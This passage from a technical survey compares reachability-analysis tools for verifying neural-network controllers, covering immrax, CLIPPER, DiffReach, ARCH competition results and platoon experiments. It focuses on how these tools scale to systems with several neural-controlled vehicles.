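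immrax, from Georgia Tech, can work with plain intervals and still avoid much of the error of simple interval arithmetic. It doubles the number of variables, giving each state variable a lower and an upper bound, and then simulates how the bounds move. Suppose a car's distance d from a target obeys d′ = −d and starts between 1 and 2 m. Simple interval arithmetic finds speeds of 1 to 2 m/s and lets the lower bound fall at 2 m/s, although only a car 2 m away moves that fast. immrax computes the speed of the lower bound using only states in which d equals that bound, so the lower bound falls at 1 m/s. After one second, the computed range is 0.37 to 0.74 m, which is exact. The simple method gives −0.81 to 1.91 m.

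With several state variables, immrax must still let the other variables range over their full intervals, and its boxes can still include corners that contain no reachable states. According to Sasaki and colleagues, a newer algorithm in immrax uses more general flat-sided shapes.

The neural-controlled example in *immrax* is a bicycle model with four states, which Harapanahalli and colleagues certified to avoid an obstacle. They took it from the same group's earlier work, where the controller had 200 neurons. In their tests, cutting each of the four ranges into six, which makes 1,296 pieces, raised the computation time from 0.018 to 0.198 seconds on a GPU and from 0.011 to 11.1 seconds on an ordinary processor.

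The GPU doesn't remove the exponential growth, however. Its running time doubled when the number of pieces rose from 625 to 1,296, so by then the time was growing in proportion to the number of pieces. At that rate, a joint problem with two such bicycles would have 1.7 million pieces and take more than four minutes.

As of the 2024 paper, immrax's proofs did not account for floating-point rounding errors. These are usually tiny, but a strict mathematical proof has to bound them.

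### CLIPPER: branch-and-bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, a tool that Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, analyses many control steps as one large computation by chaining together a copy of the network and the plant for each step. For each nonlinear term in the plant's equations, it calculates bounds at the points of a grid, then fits one flat surface below those bounds and another above them. Every part of the chain then has linear bounds, so CLIPPER can use GPU methods designed for open-loop verification.

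By default, CLIPPER draws a new box around the states after every control step, which is fast but discards links between variables. If the boxes are too large to prove the property, it carries the linear bounds back through the chain to the starting state. It can also split the problem by cutting the range of a state variable or fixing whether a neuron is on or off. Most tools cut only the initial set, but CLIPPER can also cut the set at a later step. In a test on two benchmarks with 96 pieces each, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

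Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. In eight of them the requirement is true, and CLIPPER proved six. The largest by state dimension both have six states:

- Cruise control, with 100 neurons and 50 control steps, took 0.5 seconds.
- Attitude control, which turns a rigid body such as a satellite, has 192 neurons and 30 control steps and took 3.5 seconds.

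The largest network in a completed proof was the unicycle's, with 500 neurons. That proof covered 50 control steps and took 79 seconds. CLIPPER failed on the 12-state quadrotor and on a spacecraft-docking problem with 512 neurons but only four states. It computed a reachable set for a 12-state airplane over 20 steps, but some starting states violate the airplane's requirement, so no proof was possible.

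The same experiment compared CLIPPER with older tools. Akinwande and colleagues count a problem as solved if a tool either proves the requirement or, where the requirement is false, computes a reachable set. CLIPPER's lead over CORA is smaller when only proofs are counted.

| Tool | Problems solved, of 12 | Requirements proved, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
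| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CORA also produced the smallest final set on six problems, and CLIPPER on two. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA does well where the set rotates because its shapes can rotate with the set, while CLIPPER's boxes can't.

All of these runs used a simplified plant that jumps from one control step to the next at a constant rate instead of moving continuously. The competition's organisers define this version of the benchmarks, but it can be a crude approximation when a control step lasts a second, as in spacecraft docking. The proofs also don't cover what happens between steps. CORA, immrax and CROWN-Reach normally work in continuous time, and Akinwande and colleagues had to change CROWN-Reach's code to run it at all. They compared the settings with those in each tool's competition scripts, but CORA still failed on the quadrotor that it verified in the competition's continuous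 version. The table is therefore a poor guide to how the older tools perform when used as normal.

Akinwande and colleagues also found that a network can be easier to verify than its neuron count suggests. In a first pass over the unicycle problem, only 7 of the 500 neurons could be on for some states in the computed sets and off for others. The rest had a fixed setting, so the network was nearly linear over those sets. On the competition problems, CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the imprecision came from the plant.

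To test a larger network, Akinwande and colleagues used an emergency-braking system that receives camera images. The vehicle model has only two state variables, distance and speed, but the network includes a generator that produces the images. An earlier project had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown unsafe. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, and the other 2,752 are still open. For some of the 1,116, they used a braking-distance argument that doesn't require analysing the network.

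### DiffReach: reachable sets fast enough for planning

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability* (May 2026) introduces DiffReach, which combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network, as CROWN-Reach does, but runs both on a GPU. To make this possible, DiffReach limits the polynomials to linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so that every set over n state variables fits into tables of the same size. The linear part has n × (n + 1) coefficients, or 156 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and 5,256 for six quadrotors with 72 in total.

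DiffReach also requires CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope. This keeps the network's output a linear Taylor model linked to the state, but it can make the bounds looser. When two lines of slope one half bound h₂, the follower car's next gap is 17 to 24 m, the same as with a zonotope.

The largest experiment is the 72-state group of six quadrotors. The drones fly off in six directions while a spring-like force pulls each towards the group's centre. Their starting positions and velocities can vary by 0.05, and the computation covers two seconds of flight in 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. On average, the computed position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs.

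This joint problem has six vehicles, more than in any other tool paper discussed here. But the paper doesn't say whether neural networks control the six drones. It reports only the size of the sets and the computing time, and it doesn't report a collision check. Drones coupled through a single spring-like force are probably easier to analyse than six drones whose networks each respond to the others.

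A test on a robot arm with 10 joints gave looser results than the test on six drones, even though the arm has fewer state variables (40). The computed vertical range of the arm's tip was nearly twice as wide as in simulation, and splitting the problem into 512 pieces only reduced this to 1.4 times. Each joint's angle affects the position of everything beyond it, so the arm's state variables interact more strongly than those of the loosely connected drones.

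The paper does describe a neural controller for a single quadrotor, with two layers of 64 neurons. The main difficulty was the length of the time horizon. At the basic test length, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times that of the simulated set. At five times that length, the computed set became infinite in 42% of runs, and the ratio for the remaining runs was 18.6. Splitting the ranges of the drone's three orientation angles to make eight pieces in total reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the ratio to 6.2.

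The comparison with immrax also used a quadrotor, with 128 random initial sets and a horizon of 10 steps. immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of its sets became infinite. Its results stayed much looser than DiffReach's even with the initial set split into 64 pieces.

DiffReach is fast enough to compute reachable sets while a network is being trained, so the training can penalise networks whose sets are large. In tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes an object, networks trained this way had much smaller reachable sets and performed only slightly worse at their tasks. A military developer could therefore make a policy easier to verify by training it this way, without waiting for better tools.

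### The largest reported cases

The next table gives each tool's largest closed-loop case by several measures, so different columns in a row can refer to different problems. The rows for POLAR, CORA and JuliaReach use the cases that Kochdumper and colleagues list, so POLAR's and JuliaReach's own papers may contain larger ones. The NNV row gives sizes for the competition's version of cruise control, which may differ from the system that Tran and colleagues verified.

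| Tool | Most state variables | Most neurons | Most steps | Most vehicles (neural-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 6, cruise control | 100, cruise control | 50, cruise control | 2 (1) |
| POLAR | 6, cruise control | 300, three-state benchmark | not listed | 2 (1) |
| CORA | 12, airplane | 500, unicycle | not listed | 2 (1) |
| JuliaReach | 12, airplane | 500, unicycle | not listed | 2 (1) |
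| CROWN-Reach | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| immrax | 4, bicycle | not stated | not stated | 1 (1) |
| CLIPPER (proofs only) | 6, cruise control and attitude control | 500, unicycle | 50, cruise control and unicycle | 2 (1) |
| DiffReach (sets only) | 72, six quadrotors | 128, one quadrotor | 100, six quadrotors | 6 (not stated) |

Developers choose their own examples, usually to demonstrate a new method, so these figures don't show where a tool fails. For example, the largest system in the immrax paper has four states, but Akinwande and colleagues used immrax to compute a reachable set for the 12-state airplane, and the tool's developers had already applied a related method to the 200-state platoon.

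A problem's size also doesn't reliably predict whether a tool will solve it. The CORA method that verified a 12-state airplane in 7 seconds failed on a benchmark with two states and 40 tanh neurons, which POLAR solved in 3 seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues report the airplane result as a proof, but Akinwande and colleagues found that the competition's airplane violates its requirement from some starting states. Both can be right only if the two problems differ. The starting states may differ, but Kochdumper and colleagues don't list theirs. The networks may differ too, since the older paper gives three layers of 100 neurons and the newer one gives layers of 100, 100 and 20.

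The vehicle column matters most for a comparison with swarms. Every two-vehicle case in the table is cruise control, where the car in front follows a script. The table includes no proof about two vehicles that both have neural controllers, so it doesn't directly show how much computation a second network would add.

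## What the ARCH competition has asked and what the tools have proved

The ARCH competition, named after the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems that hosts it, has had a category for neural-network controllers since 2019. Every team gets the same problems, and the organisers publish failures along with proofs. This makes it harder for developers to leave out the problems their tools fail on, as they can when they choose their own examples. Teams can still skip benchmarks, and immrax's developers reported on only five of the twelve in 2026.

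### How the competition works

The organisers call the competition friendly and don't rank the tools. They choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and acknowledge that the choice may favour some tools. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) gives times from each team's own computer. For *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), all the tools ran on shared hardware for the first time, so times from 2023 onwards are easier to compare.

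The published times don't include the time developers spent choosing settings. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark in 2026, and JuliaReach's developers used different error tolerances for different problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues wrote in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) that they would like to add a comparison on unseen problems with no tuning allowed. The next two editions reused the same twelve benchmarks, and teams kept tuning. A developer with a new vehicle or a retrained network might therefore need much longer than the published times.

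| Year | Benchmarks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | NNV, Sherlock, Verisig (inferred) |
| 2020 | 7 | NNV, OVERT, ReachNN\*, VenMAS |
| 2021 | 7 | JuliaReach, NNV, Verisig (inferred) |
| 2022 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, POLAR |
| 2023 | 10 | CORA, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2024 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, GoTube, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2025 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach, NNV |
| 2026 | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach |

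The tools given for 2019 and 2021 are inferred from the author lists in those years' reports. NNV's absence in 2026 makes little difference to what the competition shows, because *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists everything verified by NNV as also verified by CORA.

### At most two vehicles, and one neural-controlled agent

Eight of the twelve benchmarks in 2026 involve vehicles. The other four are two pendulums, the cart-pole, and TORA, a cart with a rotating weight inside.

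| Benchmark | Vehicles | Neural-controlled agents | State variables | Hidden neurons | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 1 | 6 | 100 | 5 s, 50 steps |
| VerticalCAS | 2 | 1 | 3, plus the last advisory | 100 in each of 9 networks | 10 s, 10 steps |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 | 1 | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 steps |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 1 | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 steps |
| Airplane | 1 | 1 | 12 | 220 | 2 s, 20 steps |
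| Attitude control | 1 | 1 | 6 | 192 | 3 s, 30 steps |
| Unicycle | 1 | 1 | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 steps |
| Navigation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps |

The airplane's neuron count comes from Akinwande and colleagues, and the other figures come from Sasaki and colleagues.

No benchmark has more than two vehicles or more than one neural-controlled agent. In all three two-vehicle benchmarks, the second vehicle doesn't react to the neural-controlled one. In cruise control, for example, the lead car follows a script. In docking, the network steers a spacecraft towards a passive one. The problem has only four state variables because the equations describe only the first spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the second. The property to prove is a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft get closer, so it isn't directly about collisions.

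VerticalCAS, a simplified version of a real family of collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X, is closest to an encounter between two aircraft. Once a second, a network advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither, and the pilot then chooses an acceleration from a short list. There are nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The other aircraft flies level on a fixed course and has no avoidance system.

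The VerticalCAS property is also stricter in one way than avoiding a collision, because the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, starting 25 seconds before they would meet. In one violation from the 2020 competition, the other aircraft started 129 feet below and was 97.7 feet below after three seconds. That counts as a failure, although the aircraft still had 22 seconds to separate.

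### Earlier editions

None of the seven benchmarks in 2020 had a second neural-controlled agent, even though that year's entrants included VenMAS, the tool most likely to break the one-agent pattern. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes VenMAS as a tool for several agents that interact with each other and with their environment, and whose decisions can come from neural networks. The benchmarks were cruise control, VerticalCAS, the unicycle, the airplane, TORA and the two pendulums. VenMAS's developers added extra networks to some of these problems, but only to approximate nonlinear terms, such as sines, in the equations of motion.

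GoTube could also have handled several controllers, since its developers wrote in 2024 that the new version accepted any number of neural networks, whereas the first had allowed only one. The 2024 benchmarks did not test this. GoTube's results are statistical, and its developers used a confidence level of 90%, so even a two-agent result would not have been a proof.

The other editions are unlikely to include an exception. Johnson and colleagues write that the controllers and plants in 2019 had significantly fewer dimensions than those in 2020. The 2021 edition probably used the same seven benchmarks as 2020. The 2022 and 2023 editions each had ten, which were those seven plus attitude control, the quadrotor and docking. The 2024 edition added navigation and the cart-pole.

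### The verdicts in 2026

A dash in this table means that the team listed no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | – | verified, 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | contradictory, 0.9 s | verified, 7.2 s |
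| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown (smaller set verified, 10 s) |
| Navigation, standard network | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | – | not verified |
| Navigation, robust network | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 7.6 s |
| Docking | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown (smaller set verified, 7 s) |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | – | falsified, 1.9 s |

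Cruise control is the only vehicle benchmark that all four tools verified without dispute. It is also the only one in which they proved that a moving vehicle with a neural controller keeps a safe distance from another that is braking.

VerticalCAS doesn't fit in the table because it has eight cases, one for each combination of four starting climb rates and two rules for how the pilot responds. One rule always picks the middle acceleration on the list, and the other picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together at that step. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified three cases and falsified five. JuliaReach tried only the middle rule, verifying two cases and falsifying two. No case took longer than 0.4 seconds.

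The benchmark officially requires safety for every choice the pilot could make, and neither rule covers all of them. VenMAS accounted for every choice in 2020, so its proof was stronger in this respect than the 2026 ones. It proved that the aircraft stay apart at the gentlest of the four descent rates.

The early results weren't always reliable, though. In 2020, NNV's developers reported that the aircraft came too close at all four rates, even with the middle acceleration, which contradicted VenMAS's proof for the gentlest rate. By 2023, NNV's results agreed with VenMAS's.

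The quadrotor proof is the competition's largest by number of state variables. The drone starts with its orientation known exactly and no rotation, and it has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06. The problem includes no obstacles, wind or second drone. CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach succeeded only with the much smaller initial set described earlier.

The airplane also has 12 state variables, but its result is much weaker evidence about scale, because a single bad starting state was enough to disprove safety. JuliaReach's developers started the airplane with every variable at the top of its allowed starting range, and it drifted too far sideways within seven control steps.

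No tool has proved the docking property for the full initial set. One difficulty is that the worst starting state is already close to the speed limit. A spacecraft at the nearest corner of the starting region, moving at the highest allowed speed in both directions, has a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. An over-approximation that overstates this speed by 2% would exceed the limit, and the proof would fail.

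The organisers blame the property's nonlinear formula, the only one of its kind in the competition. CORA's developers report instead that their computed set grows out of control over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach proved the same property after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which suggests that the formula isn't the whole explanation.

The cart-pole isn't a vehicle, but its 500 control steps make it the competition's longest test. CORA proved it only for the reduced initial set described earlier, and CROWN-Reach returned "unknown". In 2024, GoTube handled the full set in 40 seconds, at its 90% confidence level, and passed the quadrotor in 8 seconds. GoTube therefore did very well on problems where the computed sets tend to grow, but its statistical method doesn't provide the certainty of a proof.

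### immrax and attitude control

Because immrax supports only networks that act continuously, its 0.1-second proof for cruise control doesn't cover the sampled controller that the benchmark describes.

The 2026 report contradicts itself on attitude control. Its results table lists immrax's verdict as falsified, but immrax's developers write in the accompanying text that they verified the benchmark. The organisers name attitude control as one of two benchmarks where continuous feedback changed the outcome, which supports the table. The same contradiction appears in the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who write that immrax found counterexamples.

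The benchmark's wording may have caused the confusion. The organisers first require that the system not reach an unsafe set, then write that they want to show this specification does not hold. A team could easily record a successful proof under the wrong symbol. Without a published counterexample, immrax's result is weak evidence of whether the specification holds.

### What a second quadrotor could cost

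CROWN-Reach produced its 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor by dividing three of the starting ranges into eight parts each and a fourth into two. The run averaged about 3.4 seconds per piece, even though the server worked on pieces in parallel.

Now suppose that a team adds a second identical quadrotor and verifies the two jointly with the same grid:

1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pieces
1,048,576 × 3.4 s ≈ 3.5 million s ≈ 41 days

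A third drone would raise this to about 115 years. Both figures are probably too low, because they are based on the assumption that a joint piece takes no longer than a single-drone piece.

A better method may not need this much computation. If the drones don't react to each other, CROWN-Reach would need 2,048 pieces and just under two hours to verify them separately. If they do react, a tool could still avoid a uniform grid by subdividing only the pieces where the proof fails.

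Some tools may not need a grid. CORA's developers mention splitting for the navigation task but not for the quadrotor. In 2023 they reported that straight-line approximations of the neurons were too loose for the quadrotor, and that they succeeded by refining them. If CORA's time grew with the cube of the number of state variables, which is only an assumption, two quadrotors would take about four and a half minutes. However, drones that react strongly to each other could make CORA's sets grow until the proof fails.

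The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, although both start from a successful proof about the same drone. We can therefore infer very little from the single-drone results about how long a two-drone proof would take, and nobody has tried one in the competition.

### How training changes the difficulty

The navigation benchmark tests whether the way developers train a network affects how hard it is to verify. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has six seconds to reach a square around (0, 0). A square obstacle lies on the direct route. The benchmark includes two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

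The developers trained the first network with ordinary reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that uses individual states. For the second, they used set-based training, in which each weight update uses a whole set of possible states. This encourages the network to respond similarly to similar states, which should keep the reachable sets small.

CORA verified the standard network in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. For the standard network, it had to split the initial set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one, and its time fell from 135 to 22 seconds. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust network, as did NNV in 2025.

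Both cases have the same robot, number of neurons and number of control steps, so the difference must come from the trained weights. The set-based method comes from the Munich group that develops CORA, which could help explain why CORA benefited most, but not why the robust network was also easier for tools from other groups.

The developers of ReachNN\*, which took part in 2020, replaced networks that were hard to verify. On cruise control, the sets ReachNN\* computed became extremely large within ten control steps. The developers then trained a new network to imitate the original while responding less sharply to changes in its inputs, and ReachNN\* verified it in 529 seconds. The proof applies only to the new network, so a developer would have to install that network in the car.

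Easier verification could matter even more with several agents. If set-based training cut the pieces per drone from 640 to 25, as it did for CROWN-Reach's robot, a joint grid for two drones would shrink from 409,600 pieces to 625. Nobody has tested this in the competition either, and networks that must react quickly to neighbours may be harder to train this way.

### Network size

Sasaki and colleagues call the competition's networks "fairly simple". They report that the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, with a maximum of 12 inputs and six outputs, both in the airplane benchmark.

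The actual networks have well under a thousand neurons each. The largest is the docking controller, with 512, followed by the unicycle's, with 500. Only VerticalCAS comes close to a thousand in total, with 900 neurons across nine networks, and it uses only one of those networks at a time.

Twelve inputs would be few for a drone in a group, because a quadrotor's own state variables would use all of them. Adding three position and three velocity coordinates for one neighbour would bring the total to 18, more than any network in the competition has.

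The quadrotor's controller has about 9,300 parameters, and the docking controller has about 68,000. The image classifier from the open-loop competition has 138 million, roughly 15,000 times as many as the quadrotor's controller and 2,000 times as many as the docking controller.

### Faster proofs of the same problems

In the first competition, the three tools verified an average of fewer than two of the five benchmarks each, according to the 2024 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. In 2020, VenMAS was the only tool that verified cruise control with the original network, taking 29 seconds on a simplified, discrete-time model of the plant. NNV ran out of memory on the unicycle benchmark. OVERT took 17 hours and 45 minutes to compute 21 steps of the unicycle's motion, about two seconds of driving.

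In 2026, JuliaReach verified the unicycle over the full ten seconds in about 7 seconds. The comparison with OVERT is rough, because OVERT ran on a desktop computer and used a discrete-time version of the problem that its developers found less stable. Since 2023, the shared hardware has allowed better comparisons:

| Benchmark and tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, CORA | 5.7 s | 4.7 s | 3.1 s | 3.2 s |
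| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 61 s | 37 s | 16 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor, CORA | 358 s | 215 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | – | 3,465 s | 3,485 s | 3,466 s |
| Navigation (standard), CORA | – | unknown | 423 s | 412 s |

Most of CORA's improvement came before the 2026 edition. JuliaReach continued to speed up after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, while CROWN-Reach's quadrotor time hardly changed.

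Progress on docking meant proving the property for a larger initial set. In 2023, JuliaReach could prove it only for positions between 87 and 89 and velocities within 0.01 of zero. A year later, it covered the benchmark's full range of positions, from 70 to 106, and velocities within 0.14 of zero, a set with about 63,500 times the volume. JuliaReach's range hasn't changed since, and it still covers half the required velocities.

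The benchmarks grew much less. The 2020 and 2026 reports give the same limits on neurons, layers, inputs and outputs. The largest single network grew from 500 neurons to 512. In both years, the highest state dimension was 12 and the highest number of vehicles was two. After 2024, the organisers kept the same twelve benchmarks, partly because several remained unsolved and partly to make yearly progress easier to measure. Sasaki and colleagues describe the returning tools' verdicts as essentially unchanged from 2025.

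The lack of a benchmark with two neural-controlled agents doesn't prove that the tools would fail on such a problem. The organisers choose problems that several teams can attempt, and a tool that supports only one network might need new code for a second. The organisers suggest larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder specifications for future editions, but don't mention more neural-controlled agents.

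## Platoon experiments that vary the number of vehicles

Outside the competition, several research groups have used platoons to study problems with multiple neural-controlled vehicles. A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each one keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Researchers can add vehicles while keeping the same equations, network design and horizon, so the change in computing time is a fairly direct measure of the work each extra vehicle adds.

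### A separate problem for each car

Gates and colleagues studied a platoon in which every car has a neural controller. They wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had explicitly tackled reachable sets for several neural-controlled agents before. Each car's state consists of its speed, its acceleration and its distance error, the difference between the actual and desired gap to the car ahead. Every 0.1 s, the car's network receives the distance error and the differences in speed and acceleration between the two cars, and outputs an acceleration command. The front car follows an imaginary car that travels at the desired speed. The networks have two layers of 15 neurons and imitate model predictive control, a slower method that plans a short way ahead at every step.

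Each car reacts only to the car ahead, so its next state depends on six variables, three for each of the two cars. At each control step, the tool takes a box containing all possible values of those variables and computes a new box for the rear car. The new box gives an upper and a lower limit for each of the rear car's three variables. The tool finds each of these six limits by solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which some quadratic expression must never be negative.

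A single neuron is enough to show how a quadratic expression can prove a limit. Take a ReLU with input x between −4 and 4 and output y. The following identity proves that y is at most 4:

8(4 − y) = (4 − y)² + (x − y)² + (16 − x²) + 2y(x − y)

The two squares can't be negative, and neither can 16 − x² while x stays in its range. The last term is always zero, because a ReLU outputs either zero or its own input. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so y can't exceed 4. For a car, the solver searches for the combination of such terms that proves the lowest possible upper limit on a quantity such as the car's next speed. The expression has to include every neuron in the network.

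Gates and colleagues compared this decomposed method with Reach-SDP, the 2020 method they had extended, which treats the whole platoon as one system:

| Cars | Decomposed | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s |

Decomposed verification took about four seconds per car, and a tool could verify the cars in parallel. Joint verification of five cars took more than 11 hours, about 2,000 times the decomposed total. If both methods compute boxes, they solve the same number of semidefinite programs, 30 per control step for five cars, so the difference in time comes from the size of each program. A joint program for five cars covers about 175 quantities, while a decomposed program covers 38: six state variables, 30 neurons and two extra neurons that enforce the limits on acceleration commands.

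They also ran the decomposed method on nine cars, which have 27 state variables in total. At four seconds per car, the run would take well under a minute. There are too few joint times to predict a nine-car run with any confidence. If the time grows as a power of the number of cars, the figures for two and five cars imply about four weeks for nine. If each extra car instead multiplies the time by 6.5, the smallest increase in the table, nine cars would take more than two years.

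Gates and colleagues report that the decomposed and joint methods produced the same bounds, so decomposition lost no precision. A joint method could in principle track how the cars' states depend on each other, but Reach-SDP probably gained nothing here because it also reduced the result to a box after every step. The choice of variables also helps, because each car's state already includes its gap error and the tool doesn't have to subtract one uncertain position from another. Gates and colleagues don't report a collision check, but the lower limit on the distance error gives the smallest possible gap directly.

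The nine-car run tests less interaction between cars than one might expect from its size. It covers five control steps, or 0.5 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. The cars start with speeds between 19.95 and 20.05 m/s and distance errors of at most 0.1 either way, and the desired speed then drops by 2 m/s. Information moves back by one car per control step, so the drop affects the front car after one step and the fifth car after five, and the last four cars haven't reacted when the run ends. A car's reachable set after five steps depends on at most five cars ahead of it, so adding a tenth or hundredth car would increase computing time without testing a new kind of interaction.

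Information also flows only one way in this platoon. If the third car's speed is uncertain, the uncertainty spreads to the cars behind it but not to the cars in front. Decomposition can still work when influence runs both ways. Gates and colleagues applied the same method to a power grid with four generating areas, where adjacent areas affect each other, and computed reachable sets for three one-second steps. The method requires linear plants, which both the platoon and the grid have. It can allow for some error in the equations, and the cars' reachable sets grew when the model's coefficients were allowed to vary by 1%.

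### Fifty vehicles and one network

Jafarpour and colleagues extended a platoon to 50 vehicles, but only the leader has a neural network. Their full results, for 1.5 s of driving, show how much computing time the other vehicles add. POLAR and JuliaReach were run on a slightly easier version of the problem, without disturbances or limits on acceleration.

| Vehicles | State variables | Simpler interval method | Tighter interval method | POLAR | JuliaReach |
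|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 s | 0.64 s | 9.4 s | 0.22 s |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 s | 1.4 s | 14 s | 13 s |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 s | 3.1 s | 43 s | 60 s |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 s | 9.7 s | 316 s | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 s | 46 s | 4,256 s | failed |

With the simpler interval method, each additional vehicle added 0.03 to 0.05 s to the run time. The other methods slowed down more. Going from 20 to 50 vehicles multiplied the tighter interval method's time by nearly five and POLAR's by 13. JuliaReach was the fastest tool for one vehicle but failed at 20 with every setting Jafarpour and colleagues tried, either timing out or reaching its limit on validation steps.

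These times don't include any extra networks, but putting a network in every vehicle might not add much computing time for the simpler method. Even if each of the 49 extra networks took 0.3 s, which is as long as the entire one-vehicle run, they would add only about 15 s.

The precision of the result is harder to predict. Interval arithmetic can bound the followers' simple formula fairly well, but bounds on a network's output are usually looser, and each vehicle's uncertainty would carry over to the next. Jafarpour and colleagues don't report the widths of their bounds. They plot the sets only for nine vehicles, where the tighter method produces visibly smaller sets.

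A method that scales well with the number of vehicles can still fail over long horizons. Jafarpour and colleagues verified three of the competition's 2022 benchmarks and attribute their failure to verify the others to long horizons and a build-up of over-approximation. Their methods could compute reachable sets for 50 vehicles over 1.5 s but could not verify one quadrotor over 5 s.

### 28 neural-controlled vehicles and no time limit

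Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, proved invariance for platoons of up to 28 vehicles, all neural-controlled. Invariance means that a system that starts inside a certain region never leaves it, however long it runs. A tool can prove this without following the vehicles through time. It only has to show that, everywhere on the region's boundary, the system moves inwards or along the boundary. Over-approximation errors therefore can't build up from one time step to the next.

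Separate limits on position and speed aren't enough to keep a vehicle inside the region. Suppose each may differ from its resting value by at most 0.1. A vehicle at position 0.1 with speed 0.05 leaves this box immediately, because a controller can't change its speed instantly. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore also required the sum of position and speed to stay between −0.08 and 0.08. At position 0.1, the speed must then be −0.02 or lower, so the vehicle is already moving back. The three pairs of limits give each vehicle a six-sided region. The combined region for 28 vehicles is a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, with 168 faces.

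Their software uses CROWN to bound the network's output on each face, then checks whether the system could cross that face outwards. Training penalizes the network for every face where the bounds allow such a crossing. The proof also covers disturbances that make each vehicle's acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than intended.

All the vehicles run copies of the same network, which has six inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output. Every third vehicle is a leader, which measures its own position and speed and compares them with those of the leaders on either side. The other vehicles measure their position and speed relative to the vehicles directly in front and behind. Information therefore flows both ways along the line, unlike in the platoon that Gates and colleagues studied.

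| Vehicles | State variables | Setup | Training | Training time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 6.9 s | 0.01 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s | 0.08 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s | 0.21 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s | 0.46 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 0.82 s |

The setup time is the time spent compiling the code, and the last column is the training time divided by the number of iterations. Time per iteration grew slightly faster than the square of the number of vehicles. Since each iteration evaluates the condition on every face, checking a finished 28-vehicle platoon should take less than a second. This is joint verification, because the condition covers all 56 state variables together. It needs much less computation than the joint semidefinite programs.

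The guarantee covers only a small region around the platoon's resting state. Depending on a vehicle's place in the line, its position and speed can each deviate by up to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. Positions are presumably measured from each vehicle's assigned place, since every vehicle's resting position is zero. The position deviations of two adjacent vehicles add up to at most 1.2, so the proof also rules out collisions if their assigned places are more than 1.2 plus a vehicle's length apart. It doesn't cover how the vehicles reach this region, or what they do if a larger disturbance pushes them out of it.

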